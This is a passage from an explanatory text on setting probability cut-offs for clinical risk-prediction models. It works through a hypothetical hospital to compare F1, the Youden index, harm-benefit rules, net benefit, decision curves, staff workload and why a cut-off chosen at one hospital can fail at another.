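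In the invented hospital, the highest F1 is 0.58, so the cut-off is half that, 29%, and a missed event counts as much as 2.4 false alarms. A better model would reach a higher F1 and so have a higher cut-off, even if the harm and benefit of acting stayed the same. With a perfect model, the cut-off would approach 50%. With a useless model that gave every patient the average risk of 14.3%, flagging everyone would give an F1 of 0.25 and a cut-off of 12.5%, which every patient would exceed. Lipton and colleagues note that maximising F1 with an uninformative model always means flagging everyone, which is rarely what anyone wants when events are uncommon.

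When a team requires a certain sensitivity, such as finding at least 90% of cancers, the cut-off and the number of needless actions it has to accept depend on the model and the prevalence. Van Calster and colleagues acknowledge that such a requirement seems reasonable at first. In the invented hospital, a cut-off of 7.4% gives 90% sensitivity, with 90 events found and 206 false alarms. Among the patients nearest that cut-off, there are almost 13 false alarms for each event.

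The next table uses the invented hospital's score distributions to give the same figure for each rule at three ratios. This figure is the number of false alarms the hospital accepts, right at the cut-off, to find one more event.

| Rule | 1:1 | 6:1 | 30:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% default | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Highest F1 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 4.5 |
| Highest Youden index | 1 | 6 | 30 |
| Sensitivity of 90% | 2 | 13 | 63 |
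| Harm is one ninth of the benefit | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Only the first and last rules keep the weight given to a missed event fixed as events become rarer. A team that requires a fixed sensitivity accepts 30 times as many false alarms per event when non-events outnumber events 30:1 as when the two are equally common, probably without realising it. Fixing the sensitivity is still useful for comparing a model across several hospitals, as Wong and colleagues did at a sensitivity of 60%.

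### The number of alerts staff can answer

Some hospitals choose the cut-off based on how many alerts their staff can handle. If the invented hospital's staff can answer only 100 alerts for these 700 patients, the cut-off has to be about 33%. Of those 100 alerts, 58 correspond to events and 42 are false alarms.

Unlike the others, this rule guarantees that staff can respond. However, the number of alerts depends on how many patients are in the hospital and how ill they are, so a fixed cut-off will produce more alerts than staff can handle on a busy day. Staff may also have time for a hundredth alert that isn't worth answering. If a needless response did as much harm as a needed one did good, the hospital should stop at 50%, after 58 alerts, and leave the remaining time for other work.

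A hospital can combine the two rules by working out the cut-off from harms and benefits and raising it only if staff cannot keep up. Patients whose risk falls between the two cut-offs then go without an alert because of the staff shortage. If the right cut-off were 10%, the invented hospital would want to send about 250 alerts, and a limit of 100 would leave 28 events without a response that the hospital considered worthwhile. A hospital can instead count the shortage as part of the harm of a false positive. Wynants and colleagues suggest that where waiting lists are long, a false positive does more harm because it delays treatment for someone who needs it.

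A strict cut-off can be hard to justify without that kind of reasoning. *Machine learning-based early warning system for hemodynamic deterioration in cardiovascular ICU patients* offers hospitals two cut-offs to suit their resources, 0.32 from the Youden index and 0.85 for high specificity. If the scores are read as probabilities, 0.85 is right only when the harm of a needless response is almost six times the benefit of a needed one. That ratio is implausible for checking on an intensive care patient, unless the check takes staff away from someone sicker.

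### Finding out what people value

Health economists can estimate harms and benefits from trial results, costs and surveys of quality of life, but such data are often missing when a hospital introduces a model. Wynants and colleagues suggest a simpler method, which is to ask clinicians how many false positives they would tolerate, at most, to find one true positive. An answer of *n* gives a cut-off of 1/(1 + *n*). Asking for the lowest and highest sensible answers gives a range of cut-offs.

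Asking doctors whether they would treat everyone or nobody without a model can help check their answers. Van Calster and colleagues observe that sensible cut-offs often lie below the prevalence when doctors would treat everyone, and above it when they would treat nobody. This follows from the rule, because a patient about whom nothing is known has a risk equal to the prevalence. If the invented hospital's doctors would rather treat all 700 patients than none, but give a cut-off of 30%, their answers conflict unless limited resources explain it.

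Clinicians' answers to direct questions about acceptable trade-offs are not very reliable. Kostopoulou, Pálfi and colleagues (2025), in *Determinants of Physicians' Referrals for Suspected Cancer Given a Risk-Prediction Algorithm*, asked 200 general practitioners in England how many urgent referrals without cancer they would accept for each cancer found. The median answer was 33, which implies a risk threshold close to the 3% at which national guidance recommends referral. But 17% said 90 or more, and the answers clustered around 20, 50 and the top of the scale, so many may have been putting a number to a vague idea such as "lots".

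The doctors had earlier decided whether to refer nine fictional patients with possible bowel cancer. The number of false alarms they said they would accept did not predict those decisions, but their ratings of how much worse it is to miss a cancer than to refer someone needlessly did so weakly. The doctors' views about the two errors therefore affected their decisions, but asking for a ratio did not reveal those views.

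Researchers can give doctors cases with known risks and record whom they would treat, instead of asking them for numbers. *A new method for determining physician decision thresholds using empiric, uncertain recommendations* did this for raised pressure in the eye, which can lead to glaucoma. The most common cut-offs agreed with expert opinion and formal decision analysis, but some doctors would have treated most of the cases and others almost none. *How do physicians decide to treat* tested 41 physicians on cases of lung clots and leukaemia. Fewer chose treatment as its benefit fell relative to its harm, as the rule predicts. Allowing for regret made the rule fit their choices slightly better.

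### Inferring values from behaviour

Patel, Steinberg and colleagues (2021), in *Learning decision thresholds for risk stratification models from aggregate clinician behavior*, used real treatment decisions. They took 4,705 patients at Stanford Medicine whose doctors had checked their cholesterol between 2009 and 2013 and calculated each patient's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease with equations published in 2013. They then fitted a curve for the chance that a doctor had prescribed a statin:

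log-odds of a prescription = *a* + *b* × log(risk)

The curve reached 50% at a risk of 23.0%, which Patel and colleagues interpret as the point where doctors were collectively indifferent between treating and not treating. The chance of a prescription equalled the overall prescription rate of 22.2% at a risk of 3.6%, but they acknowledge that this second threshold has no meaning in decision theory. Among 23,291 later patients, the two thresholds were 23.7% and 3.9%, so publishing the equations seems to have changed little.

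The method is inexpensive, and a hospital can use it to compare a proposed cut-off with current practice before anyone has used the model. It can also show whether doctors treat one group of patients at a lower level of risk than another, provided the model is calibrated in both groups.

But the statin curve is shallow. The two published points imply that doubling a patient's risk multiplied the odds of a prescription by only 1.6, and that about a third of patients with a 7.5% risk received a statin. If all doctors had used a cut-off of 23%, the curve would have been much steeper. The 50% point is therefore an average over many different habits, patient preferences and cholesterol targets.

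Patel and colleagues also warn that past practice may be out of date or biased, and that using it to set the cut-off would make it permanent. In their study, guidelines that defined high risk as 20% seemed to support the 23.0%. Epic Research reports that the American heart associations replaced the risk equations in March 2026 and lowered the risk for considering treatment from 7.5% to 3%. The new equations estimate risk differently, so the two percentages are not directly comparable, but a hospital that had copied its doctors' habits would now be much further from the guideline.

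### Six methods for one decision

*What constitutes high risk for venous thromboembolism?* (Mittman, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods for the same decision, whether to give a hospital patient a blood thinner to prevent clots. Guidelines recommend it for patients at high risk but don't specify how high the risk must be. The study used records of 47,889 patients at ten Cleveland Clinic hospitals and a survey of 214 doctors there.

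| Method | Cut-off | Patients at or above it |
|---|---|---|
| Any expected benefit, ignoring cost | 0.3% | 100% |
| Youden index | 0.9% | 35% |
| Cost-effectiveness at $100,000 per year of healthy life | 1.0% | 30% |
| Risk at which doctors treated half of patients | 1.25% | 26% |
| Clot rate at the usual cut-off of an older points score | 1.5% | 19% |
| What doctors said | 5.4% | Under 4% |

Doctors' answers implied that they considered a 5.4% risk of a clot high, but doctors at the same hospitals treated patients as if the cut-off were near 1%. The 5.4% comes from asking doctors how many patients they would treat to prevent one clot. The median answer was 50. Dividing 1/50 by the share of clots that the drug prevents gives the cut-off. The article puts that share at 46%, so the cut-off should be 4.3%. The 5.4% matches the 37% share in an earlier version of the study, *What Constitutes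 High Risk for Venous Thromboembolism?* (Mittman, Hu and colleagues, 2024). Both cut-offs are far above the one implied by how doctors treated patients.

The survey also asked doctors directly what risk of a clot they would call high. The median answer was 5%, which agrees with the median from the other question. But in the earlier version, Mittman and colleagues found that doctors who gave a low cut-off on one question were no more likely to give a low cut-off on the other (correlation −0.05). The agreement between the medians is therefore weak evidence of what any individual doctor values.

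Four methods give cut-offs between 0.9% and 1.5%, but their agreement is weak evidence that any particular value is right, because three of them gave different values in different patients. Mittman and colleagues find the agreement reassuring and recommend that guidelines adopt a standard range. However, the Youden index follows the event rate, which was about 1% in these patients, so it would be near 1% whatever the harms of bleeding. The 2024 version used other patients, whose predicted risks were lower. In that version, the Youden index and the points score both gave 0.52% and doctors' behaviour gave 0.55%, and the researchers concluded that the best cut-off was about 0.5%. The cost-effective cut-off was 1.0% in both versions.

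### When people disagree

These studies support the main practical objection to the harm-benefit rule, that few teams can agree on the values it requires. Guideline committees disagree too. Wynants and colleagues note that American heart associations lowered the risk threshold for preventive statins in 2013 and that a federal task force then set a higher one.

Patients also differ from each other and from their doctors in the level of risk at which they would choose treatment. One woman may want surgery at a 3% risk of cancer because she could not live with the uncertainty, while another may refuse it at 15% because she has already had a bad reaction to an anaesthetic. A single cut-off does not account for these preferences. Where there is time to talk, the doctor can tell the patient her risk and let her decide, using the recommended cut-off as a starting point.

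The Youden index and the 50% default also assume a value for a missed event, so disagreement about that value is not a reason to prefer them. A team that cannot decide between five and fifteen false alarms per event has still ruled out the 50% default, which assumes one. Smits adds that even knowing which error is worse helps.

The disagreement may also affect fewer patients than the range suggests. Clinicians' cut-offs for ADNEX ranged from 5% to 40%. In the data from Wynants and colleagues, a 6% cut-off flagged about 63% of women and a 41% cut-off flagged about 41%, so clinicians near the two ends of the range would have made the same decision for almost four in five women. ADNEX separates patients unusually well, and a weaker model would put more of them between the two cut-offs.

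### Cut-offs fitted to few events

The cut-off chosen by rules such as the Youden index and F1 can also depend on chance, because researchers usually try many cut-offs on one dataset and keep the best. The Youden index is almost flat near its peak. In the invented hospital, its true value is 0.60 at a cut-off of one in seven (14%) and 0.59 at both 10% and 20%. With 100 events, chance alone gives the measured sensitivity a standard error of four percentage points, so another 700 patients from the same population could easily favour a different cut-off. Staff would get about 250 alerts at 10% and 156 at 20%, even though the index is nearly the same at both.

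The hip-fracture study has the same problem. The index was 0.256 at a 30% cut-off, 0.258 at 34% and 0.256 at 35%. One more or one fewer death among the flagged patients would change it by 0.007, so the data give no real reason to prefer 34%.

Choosing the highest of many uncertain values also makes the model look better than it is, because part of the best cut-off's lead is usually due to chance and will not carry over to new patients. Karahan and colleagues chose their cut-off and measured its sensitivity on the same 517 patients, so their figure of 51.7% is probably somewhat too high. In their discussion, they suggest that cut-offs of 30% or 35% could reach a sensitivity of 70% to 80%, but the sensitivities in their own table are 59% and 48%.

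*Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* measured the effect of choosing a cut-off from a small sample. It used data from 100 earlier studies with 44,503 participants, enough to establish the best cut-off for the whole population. Cut-offs chosen from smaller samples varied around that value and made the questionnaire look more accurate than it was. They exaggerated its sensitivity, though less as samples grew, while specificity was off by no more than one percentage point. Sensitivity is affected more because it is calculated only from people with depression, who are the smaller group. Samples in this kind of research are often very small. In a review of 172 studies, the median study had 194 participants and about 20 cases of depression. Three quarters of the studies found a best cut-off that differed from the standard one, and in 40%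 of those, the researchers recommended using theirs instead.

Fixing the cut-offs in advance avoids the selection problem but doesn't remove the uncertainty. Tong, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically interpretable machine learning model for early detection of diabetic retinopathy*, predicted eye damage in Chinese patients with diabetes, with a little over six unaffected patients for every case. They reported results at cut-offs of 10%, 20% and 40%, which they had specified beforehand, and gave the Youden cut-off only as an exploratory figure. At 10%, the model found 27 of the 42 cases in the test set, a sensitivity of 64%. With so few cases, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 77%. Moving the cut-off between 20% and 40% made little difference, because only three of the 298 test patients had predicted risks in that range.

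A cut-off based on harms and benefits does not depend on a sample of events, although the estimates of its sensitivity and PPV do. A hospital can set the cut-off before seeing any outcomes and use all of its data to check the model's calibration.

### When no cut-off is needed

A cut-off is necessary when a computer triggers alerts, or when emergency staff have no time to think about probabilities. Many other uses of a risk model do not need one. Wynants and colleagues give the example of couples having difficulty conceiving. Models are only moderately good at separating those who will conceive from those who won't, but a couple can still use a calibrated estimate of their chances when deciding whether to start treatment. Dividing couples into high and low groups would give them less information for that decision.

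Researchers who are still developing a model don't need a cut-off either. Like McDermott and colleagues, Smits recommends the AUC at that stage. Wynants and colleagues would also check calibration, and then report sensitivity, specificity and predictive values at several cut-offs across the range clinicians consider reasonable. They advise choosing a single cut-off only after validating the model, when the hospital knows which decision the model will support and what resources are available. Publishing one cut-off as part of the model encourages other hospitals to copy it for decisions with quite different harms and benefits.

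## Testing whether the cut-off helps: net benefit and workload

Once a hospital has chosen a cut-off, it needs to know whether acting on it does more good than having no model at all. *Net benefit* puts true positives and false alarms on one scale. For a cut-off *t* and *n* patients,

net benefit = true positives/*n* − (false positives/*n*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

The weight *t*/(1 − *t*) is the odds of the cut-off, which by the harm-benefit rule equals the harm of a needless action divided by the benefit of a needed one. At a cut-off of one in seven the weight is 1/6, so six false alarms cancel out one true positive. For the invented hospital, this gives

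80/700 − (120/700) × 1/6 = 0.114 − 0.029 = 0.086

Without a model, the hospital could respond to nobody, which has a net benefit of zero, or to everybody, which has a net benefit of 100/700 − (600/700)/6, also zero. The two values are equal only because the cut-off equals the prevalence.

A net benefit of 0.086 (60/700) means the alert is worth as much as one that found 60 of the 100 events, or 8.6 events per 100 patients, with no false alarms. The highest possible net benefit for any model is the prevalence, 0.143.

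Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, distinguish this net benefit for the treated from a net benefit for the untreated, which counts the healthy patients whom the hospital leaves alone. The alert spares 480 healthy patients and misses 20 events. Each missed event offsets six spared patients, so the net benefit for the untreated is 480 − 120 = 360 out of 700 patients. Compared with responding to everyone, the alert saves the equivalent of 51 needless responses per 100 patients, after deducting the missed events.

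### Drawing and reading a decision curve

A decision curve shows net benefit over a range of cut-offs. Vickers, Van Calster and colleagues (2023), in *Decision curve analysis*, date the method to 2006 and count close to 2,000 papers a year that mention it in their abstracts. To draw one:

1. Agree with clinicians on the lowest and highest cut-offs that anyone could reasonably want for this action.
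2. At each cut-off in that range, count the true and false positives, weight the false ones by the odds of that cut-off, and plot the net benefit.
3. Add a flat line at zero for treating nobody ("treat none").
4. Add a line for treating everybody ("treat all"). It starts at the prevalence when the cut-off is zero and falls through zero where the cut-off equals the prevalence.

The table gives points on the curve for the invented hospital, with net benefit per 100 patients.

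| Cut-off | Events found | False alarms | False alarms that cancel one event | Net benefit, model | Net benefit, treat all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 94 | 263 | 19 | 11.5 | 9.8 |
| 10% | 86 | 164 | 9 | 9.7 | 4.8 |
| One in seven | 80 | 120 | 6 | 8.6 | 0 |
| 20% | 73 | 84 | 4 | 7.4 | −7.1 |
| 50% | 41 | 17 | 1 | 3.4 | −71.4 |

The model is worth using at thresholds where its curve is above both the treat-all and treat-none lines. The higher of those lines is treat all below the prevalence and treat none above it. At a 5% threshold, the model is only slightly better than treating everyone, because a team that would accept 19 false alarms to catch one event has little reason to leave anyone untreated.

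A decision curve matters only over the agreed range of cut-offs. Vickers and colleagues describe a comparison of two models for deciding which men with a raised PSA, a blood marker, need a prostate biopsy. The models had AUCs of 0.67 and 0.61, but the better one was somewhat miscalibrated, so those figures alone were not enough to choose between them. The decision curve showed that neither model had a higher net benefit than biopsying every man unless the cut-off was above 30%, and few men would want to wait until their risk of cancer reached 30% before having a biopsy.

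The highest point on the curve does not necessarily mark the best cut-off. Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, show that net benefits at different cut-offs are not comparable without further assumptions, because the weight on a false alarm changes with the cut-off. To compare two cut-offs for the same action, the hospital has to keep the weight fixed. In the table, net benefit is higher at 5% than at one in seven. But if six false alarms cancel one event, the 5% cut-off is worth 94 − 263/6, or about 50 events, and the cut-off of one in seven is worth 60.

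Summing net benefit across the whole curve has the same problem. In *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit*, Chi and Birbil (2026) train a points score to maximise a weighted sum of net benefits at several cut-offs. The weights determine how much each cut-off counts, so there needs to be a clinical reason for choosing them.

### Why a model can be worse than no model

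Hoessly (2026), in *Why Decision Curves Go Above or Below Treat-All and Treat-None*, rewrites net benefit using figures that clinicians already know:

net benefit = share flagged × (PPV − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

gain over treat all = share unflagged × (*t* − event rate among the unflagged)/(1 − *t*)

A model therefore beats treating no one exactly when its PPV is above the cut-off, and beats treating everyone exactly when the event rate among unflagged patients is below the cut-off. In the invented hospital, the model meets both conditions at a cut-off of one in seven, because its PPV is 40% and the event rate among unflagged patients is 4%.

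A calibrated model does at least as well, on average, as flagging everyone or flagging no one, because everyone it flags has a risk at or above the cut-off and everyone else has a risk below it. If a model overestimates risk, it also flags patients whose true risk is below the cut-off, which lowers the event rate in the flagged group. For example, the model that the hospital trained on rebalanced data flags the same 200 patients at a cut-off of 50% as the original does at one in seven. Their event rate is 40%, below the 50% the team wants, so the net benefit is (80 − 120)/700, or −5.7 per 100 patients, and the hospital would do better not to use the model at this cut-off.

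Underestimating risk does harm at low cut-offs. If the model's predicted odds were instead six times too low, a 5% cut-off would leave 565 patients unflagged, of whom 32 (5.7%) have the event. Net benefit would be 9.2 per 100, less than the 9.8 from treating everyone.

In both examples the ranking is intact, so recalibration would restore the lost net benefit. Millard and colleagues suggest plotting a second curve, the *upper envelope*, which shows the highest net benefit that any cut-off on the model's scores could reach at each weight. For the rebalanced model at 50%, the envelope is at 3.4 and the actual curve is at −5.7. Recalibration could recover the difference, about nine events per 100 patients. If the envelope is barely above the reference lines, the hospital needs a better model.

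A model can be calibrated over the whole population and still do harm in part of it. Hoessly constructs a case with 50 men, 50 women and a cut-off of 50%. The model gives every patient a risk of either 80% or 20%, and both figures match the event rates when men and women are pooled. But only 40% of the flagged men have the event, so the men would be better off if none of them were treated. The women would be better off if all of them were treated, because 60% of those the model leaves unflagged have the event. A hospital can detect this only by drawing the curve for each group.

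The test data also need the same class ratio as the patients the model will be used on. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* shows this for nested case-control studies, which include all the patients with the event but only a sample of the rest. If the invented hospital tested its alert on its 100 events and 100 of its 600 other patients, it would count 80 true positives and 20 false alarms. Net benefit would be 0.38 for the alert and 0.42 for treating everyone, so the hospital would wrongly drop the alert. Counting each sampled patient without the event six times gives the alert's correct net benefit, 0.086.

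### Measures that a wrong model can win

Teams often judge a cut-off by accuracy, F1 or the Youden index instead of net benefit. None of these is proper at most clinical cut-offs, meaning that a model with wrong risks can score better than one with the correct risks. Van Calster and colleagues show this with 2,000 simulated datasets of 1,000 patients each, in which they know every patient's true risk. The event occurs in 30% of patients and the cut-off is 10%. They compare the correct risks with distorted ones. Each distortion divides every risk below a chosen point by ten and raises every risk above it to nearly 100%.

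| | Correct risks | Distorted around 30% | Distorted around 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| F1 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Youden index | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Net benefit | 0.231 | 0.183 | 0.096 |

The distorted models score better because the distortions move the effective cut-off. The first moves it to the prevalence, where the Youden index peaks. The second moves it to 50%, where accuracy is highest, because a patient's predicted risk now reaches 10% only if the true risk is at least 50%. Net benefit falls in both cases because it is still calculated with the weight that the team chose. Treating everyone would give a net benefit of about 0.227 here, so both distorted models are worse than no model, and even the correct model is only slightly better.

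The published version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*, concludes that every classification measure it covers is improper unless the cut-off is 50% or the prevalence. Accuracy is proper at 50%, and the Youden index is proper at the prevalence. Van Calster and colleagues say F1 is also proper at the prevalence, but that looks like a coincidence of their simulation. F1 peaks at a cut-off of half its highest value, which in the simulation was half of 0.56, close to the prevalence of 30%. In the invented hospital, F1 is 0.53 at the prevalence and 0.58 at a cut-off of 29%, so even with the cut-off at the prevalence, a model that understated the risks could score higher than one that got them right.

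The problem also appears in real data. Van Calster and colleagues tested ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, on 894 women, 434 of whom had cancer, which was 23% more cancers than the model predicted. After recalibration, accuracy at the 10% cut-off fell from 0.79 to 0.69 and F1 from 0.82 to 0.76, even though the predicted risks were now closer to the truth. Net benefit hardly changed, going from 0.443 to 0.444. The recalibrated model found about 13 more cancers and flagged about 105 more benign tumours. That is about eight extra benign tumours for each extra cancer, just within the nine that a 10% cut-off allows.

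Predicted risks can be badly wrong without changing net benefit, so long as no patient crosses the cut-off. When Van Calster and colleagues distorted the risks around the 10% cut-off, net benefit stayed at 0.231. Their recommended set therefore also includes the AUC, a smoothed calibration plot and a plot of the predicted risks in patients with and without the event. They allow sensitivity with specificity, or PPV with NPV, as additional descriptive measures, provided both in the pair are reported.

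### Disputed weights and actions that don't work

The weight on a false alarm is a judgement, and Hoessly warns that net benefit becomes arbitrary unless the cut-off is based on the harms and benefits of a specific action. Plotting net benefit over a range of cut-offs makes the result less dependent on any one judgement. *Developing a practical machine learning model to predict post implantation syndrome*, on a complication of aneurysm repair, reports that its model beat both reference lines at cut-offs from 10% to 35%. At 20%, the model's net benefit was 6.7 per 100 patients in the first test and 5.9 in later patients, compared with −4.0 for treating everyone. Doctors who disagree about the cut-off within that range can still agree to use the model. If the curves cross inside the range, the disagreement matters, and different patients may reasonably make different choices.

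A more serious weakness is that the formula counts every true positive as receiving the full benefit of the action. If the invented hospital's treatment works half as well as the team assumed, the 80 true positives count as only 40, the false alarms still subtract 20, and net benefit falls from 0.086 to 0.029. If the treatment works a quarter as well, net benefit is zero. Net benefit falls less when staff ignore half of the alerts at random, because the benefits and harms both halve.

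The Houston sepsis alert produced 2,253 true positives and 4,930 false alarms in 145,885 encounters. If nine false alarms cancel one true positive, its net benefit is 1.2 per 100 encounters, which would be respectable given that sepsis occurs in fewer than four per 100. But half of the true positives came after sepsis had begun, and if those have no value, the net benefit falls to 0.4 per 100.

Ehrmann, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Making machine learning matter to clinicians*, say developers should measure a model's actionability before its calibration or net benefit. That order seems right, because plotting a decision curve for a warning that changes nothing is wasted effort. *When impact trials are not feasible* offers decision curves as a substitute for trials, but a curve shows only potential impact, not whether the action works.

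### Small and uncertain differences

Gains in net benefit are often small. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice* reports that cardiac surgery researchers seldom calculate net benefit, and that one large comparison that included it found only a modest advantage for machine learning over the established risk score.

A small difference in net benefit can still matter. Vickers and colleagues describe a hypothetical biopsy model tested on 600 men. At a 10% cut-off, its net benefit was 0.1674, compared with 0.1574 for biopsying everyone. The difference of 0.01 is equivalent to finding one extra cancer per 100 men. Multiplying it by nine expresses the same gain as nine fewer biopsies per 100 men, with missed cancers already counted against the model.

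The difference in that example is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.058). Vickers and colleagues argue that this should not stop anyone from using the model, because a doctor has to make a decision and the best choice is the option with the highest expected benefit, even if its advantage is small. Achieving significance would require four or five times as many men at the 10% cut-off, and at 5% even 250,000 would probably be too few. Vickers and colleagues would use the uncertainty to decide whether more research is worthwhile, for example by estimating the probability that the model is really the best option.

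Others disagree. Vickers and colleagues quote an editorial in which Kerr and colleagues say that policy makers "need some quantification of uncertainty", especially where current practice is to treat nobody. Hoessly also recommends confidence bands.

The argument against significance tests is persuasive when a hospital must choose between two options that cost about the same to run. But a new alert takes money, training and attention that the net benefit formula leaves out, so a hospital has good reason to want more than just over an even chance that the alert is the better option before installing it.

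Very small studies show why the uncertainty in net benefit needs reporting. *Development and validation of a predictive model for short-term symptom relief*, on organophosphate poisoning, tested its model on 42 patients. At a 10% cut-off, net benefit was 0.254 (95% confidence interval 0.127 to 0.384), compared with 0.233 for treating everyone. The paper reports this difference as 19 fewer unnecessary interventions per 100 patients. But each true positive among 42 patients adds 0.024 to net benefit, more than the difference of 0.021, so the model would have done worse than treating everyone if it had missed one more patient with the event.

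### When staff cannot answer every alert

The usual formula also holds only if someone responds to every flagged patient. Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023), in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, use *realized net benefit* for the net benefit that remains after shortages, and show how a limit such as three free intensive care beds reduces it. Converting surgical beds for patients at very high risk recovers some of the loss, but each false positive then subtracts more from net benefit.

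Suppose staff at the invented hospital can answer only 100 of the 200 alerts. If they answer at random, they reach 40 events and 60 false alarms, and net benefit halves to 4.3 per 100 patients. If they answer the highest risks first, they reach 58 events and 42 false alarms, and net benefit is 7.3. Staff can therefore avoid most of the loss, but only if they can tell which alerts are more urgent, so the alerts can't all show the same message.

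Chan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions*, simulated this problem with records of 85,160 encounters at eight NewYork-Presbyterian hospitals, where one physician assistant covers about 200 patients per shift. They assumed the assistant would have a 60% chance of checking a flagged patient and a 10% chance of checking an unflagged one, perhaps at a colleague's request. When there was too little time for all the checks, they randomly selected which ones took place.

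The assistant who checks flagged patients sits idle if too few are flagged, and may spend time on low-risk patients that sick ones need if too many are. For Epic's sepsis model, the best policy was to flag the top 8%, or 16 patients, when the assistant could make up to about 28 checks. If the assistant has time for more checks, the hospital should flag more patients until the checks fill the shift. With fixed cut-offs that flagged the top 20% or 40% regardless of staffing, the assistant reached up to 40% fewer sepsis cases in time.

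Staffing also changed which model was better. Epic's model had a higher AUC (0.826) than the one Chan and colleagues trained (0.806). But with 10 to 30 checks per shift, the second model reached 13% more cases on average, because it did better at the top of the list, the only part assistants had time to check.

The two probabilities were a clinician's estimates rather than observed rates, and the simulation assumes that a needless check does no harm beyond the time it takes. The 40% is therefore a reason for caution about fixed cut-offs, not a forecast for any hospital. A model that ranks patients better still helps when time is short. *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support* simulated providers with a limited schedule for preventing readmissions. They saw about the same number of patients with either of two versions of a model, but the version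 with an AUC of 0.85 identified many more future readmissions than the one with an AUC of 0.73.

### Workload in terms that staff use

Few nurses will find a net benefit of 0.086 informative. They can judge how many alerts will arrive each day, how many will be false for each true one, and how many patients they will have to assess to find one event. The last figure is the *number needed to evaluate*, which is 1 divided by the PPV. If the invented hospital's 700 patients arrive over four weeks, the figures are:

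| Cut-off | Alerts per day | False alerts per true one | Number needed to evaluate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.1 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| One in seven | 7.1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 5% | 12.8 | 2.8 | 3.8 |

If each response takes 20 minutes, the responses in the middle row take almost two and a half hours of staff time a day, and those in the bottom row take more than four.

Hoessly's first condition, that an alert beats treating nobody, is met when the number needed to evaluate is below 1/*t*, which is 7 at a cut-off of one in seven and 20 at 5%. This is easy to satisfy because the number needed to evaluate is an average over all flagged patients, so it doesn't show how many false alarms come with the last few events detected. Lowering the cut-off from one in seven to 5% raises the number needed to evaluate only from 2.5 to 3.8, although each extra event detected brings about 10 extra false alarms. A team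 deciding whether to lower its cut-off should ask for the number of extra false alarms per extra event.

None of these figures measures a model's value, since a model that misses more events also sends fewer alerts. They are useful for planning only if they count every alert that reaches staff, not just the number of patients who set one off. In the Berlin intensive care data, patients without sepsis still set off 0.14 alarms per patient per hour after muting, which comes to 67 false alarms a day in a unit with 20 such patients.

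## Why a cut-off set in one hospital fails in another

A second hospital installs the invented hospital's model and keeps its cut-off of one in seven. It also has 100 patients with the event, but among 3,000 patients instead of 700, so patients without the event outnumber those with it by 29 to 1. Suppose that patients with the event have the same spread of scores in both hospitals, and so do patients without it. The AUC is then still 0.88, and sensitivity and specificity are still 80%. The alert still finds 80 events, but it also flags 20% of the 2,900 patients without the event, producing 580 false alarms instead of 120. The PPV falls from 40% to 12%.

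If six false alarms still cancel out one true positive, the net benefit is

80/3,000 − (580/3,000) × 1/6 = 0.027 − 0.032 = −0.006

At the first hospital it was 0.086. The second hospital would do better with no alerts at all.

For patients at the cut-off, the likelihood ratio is still 1, so the odds of the event stay at 1 to 29. The model's predicted risk for these patients is one in seven, but their true risk is one in thirty. Staff who meant to accept six false alarms to catch one more event are accepting 29. The model still ranks patients as well as before, so moving the cut-off would solve this particular problem.

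### The same prevalence with different patients

That example assumes the extra 2,300 patients without the event resemble the first 600. If they instead resemble the outpatients in the AUC example, who all scored below every patient with the event, none of them sets off an alert.

| | First hospital (6:1) | 29:1, similar patients | 29:1, extra patients all healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events found (of 100) | 80 | 80 | 80 |
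| False alarms | 120 | 580 | 120 |
| AUC | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Specificity | 80% | 80% | 96% |
| PPV | 40% | 12% | 40% |
| Net benefit per 100 patients | 8.6 | −0.6 | 2.0 |

The two 29:1 hospitals have the same prevalence, but the alert does harm in one and good in the other. In the hospital with similar patients, the event is rarer for a reason the model's inputs don't capture, so the predicted odds are almost five times too high for everyone. In the hospital with healthy extra patients, the inputs do capture the difference, so a predicted risk of one in seven is still accurate. Prevalence alone is therefore not enough to predict how a cut-off will perform at a new hospital.

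### Other causes and the signs they leave

Hospitals that differ in prevalence often also differ in case mix, the make-up of the patient population. Patients who are already very ill have abnormal blood tests and vital signs whether or not they have sepsis, which makes it harder to separate those with sepsis from those without. The same problem can arise between departments of one hospital. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* reports that 95% of clinical variables had a statistically significant association with sepsis in the emergency department, but only 38% in intensive care. Significance depends on the number of patients, so the gap may exaggerate the difference. But scores with fixed rules also separated patients less well in departments where their component variables were weaker, while the performance of machine-learning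 models varied less.

Measurements can also differ between sites, even when the patients are alike. In *Evaluating the generalisability of region-naïve machine learning algorithms*, Duta, Kariuki and colleagues (2025) built models that identify epilepsy from the answers to eight questions, such as whether the person has bitten their tongue during an episode. Interviewers asked the questions in local languages at sites in South Africa, Tanzania, Uganda, Kenya and Ghana. The weight of each question and the best cut-off varied markedly between sites. The model from Kilifi in Kenya had an AUC of 0.97 in Kilifi and a median AUC of 0.84 at the other sites. Duta and colleagues suspect that the cultural context of diagnosis explains much of this variation.

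When a hospital records the event differently, the scores and alerts stay the same, but different alerts count as true positives. Dutta and colleagues showed this by applying three definitions of sepsis to the same encounters.

Treatment and testing habits affect a model through its inputs. The scores of Epic's first sepsis model, for instance, depended partly on how early a hospital's doctors prescribed antibiotics. The software in the prediction model, or in the equipment that supplies its data, can also change. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, which covered 498 British breast-screening machines, found a range of image-processing versions, processing settings and radiation doses, but did not measure their effect on any AI system. Makers of approved mammography models also update them regularly, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence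 model*, so a hospital may still be using a cut-off chosen for an earlier version.

Each cause tends to leave a different pattern:

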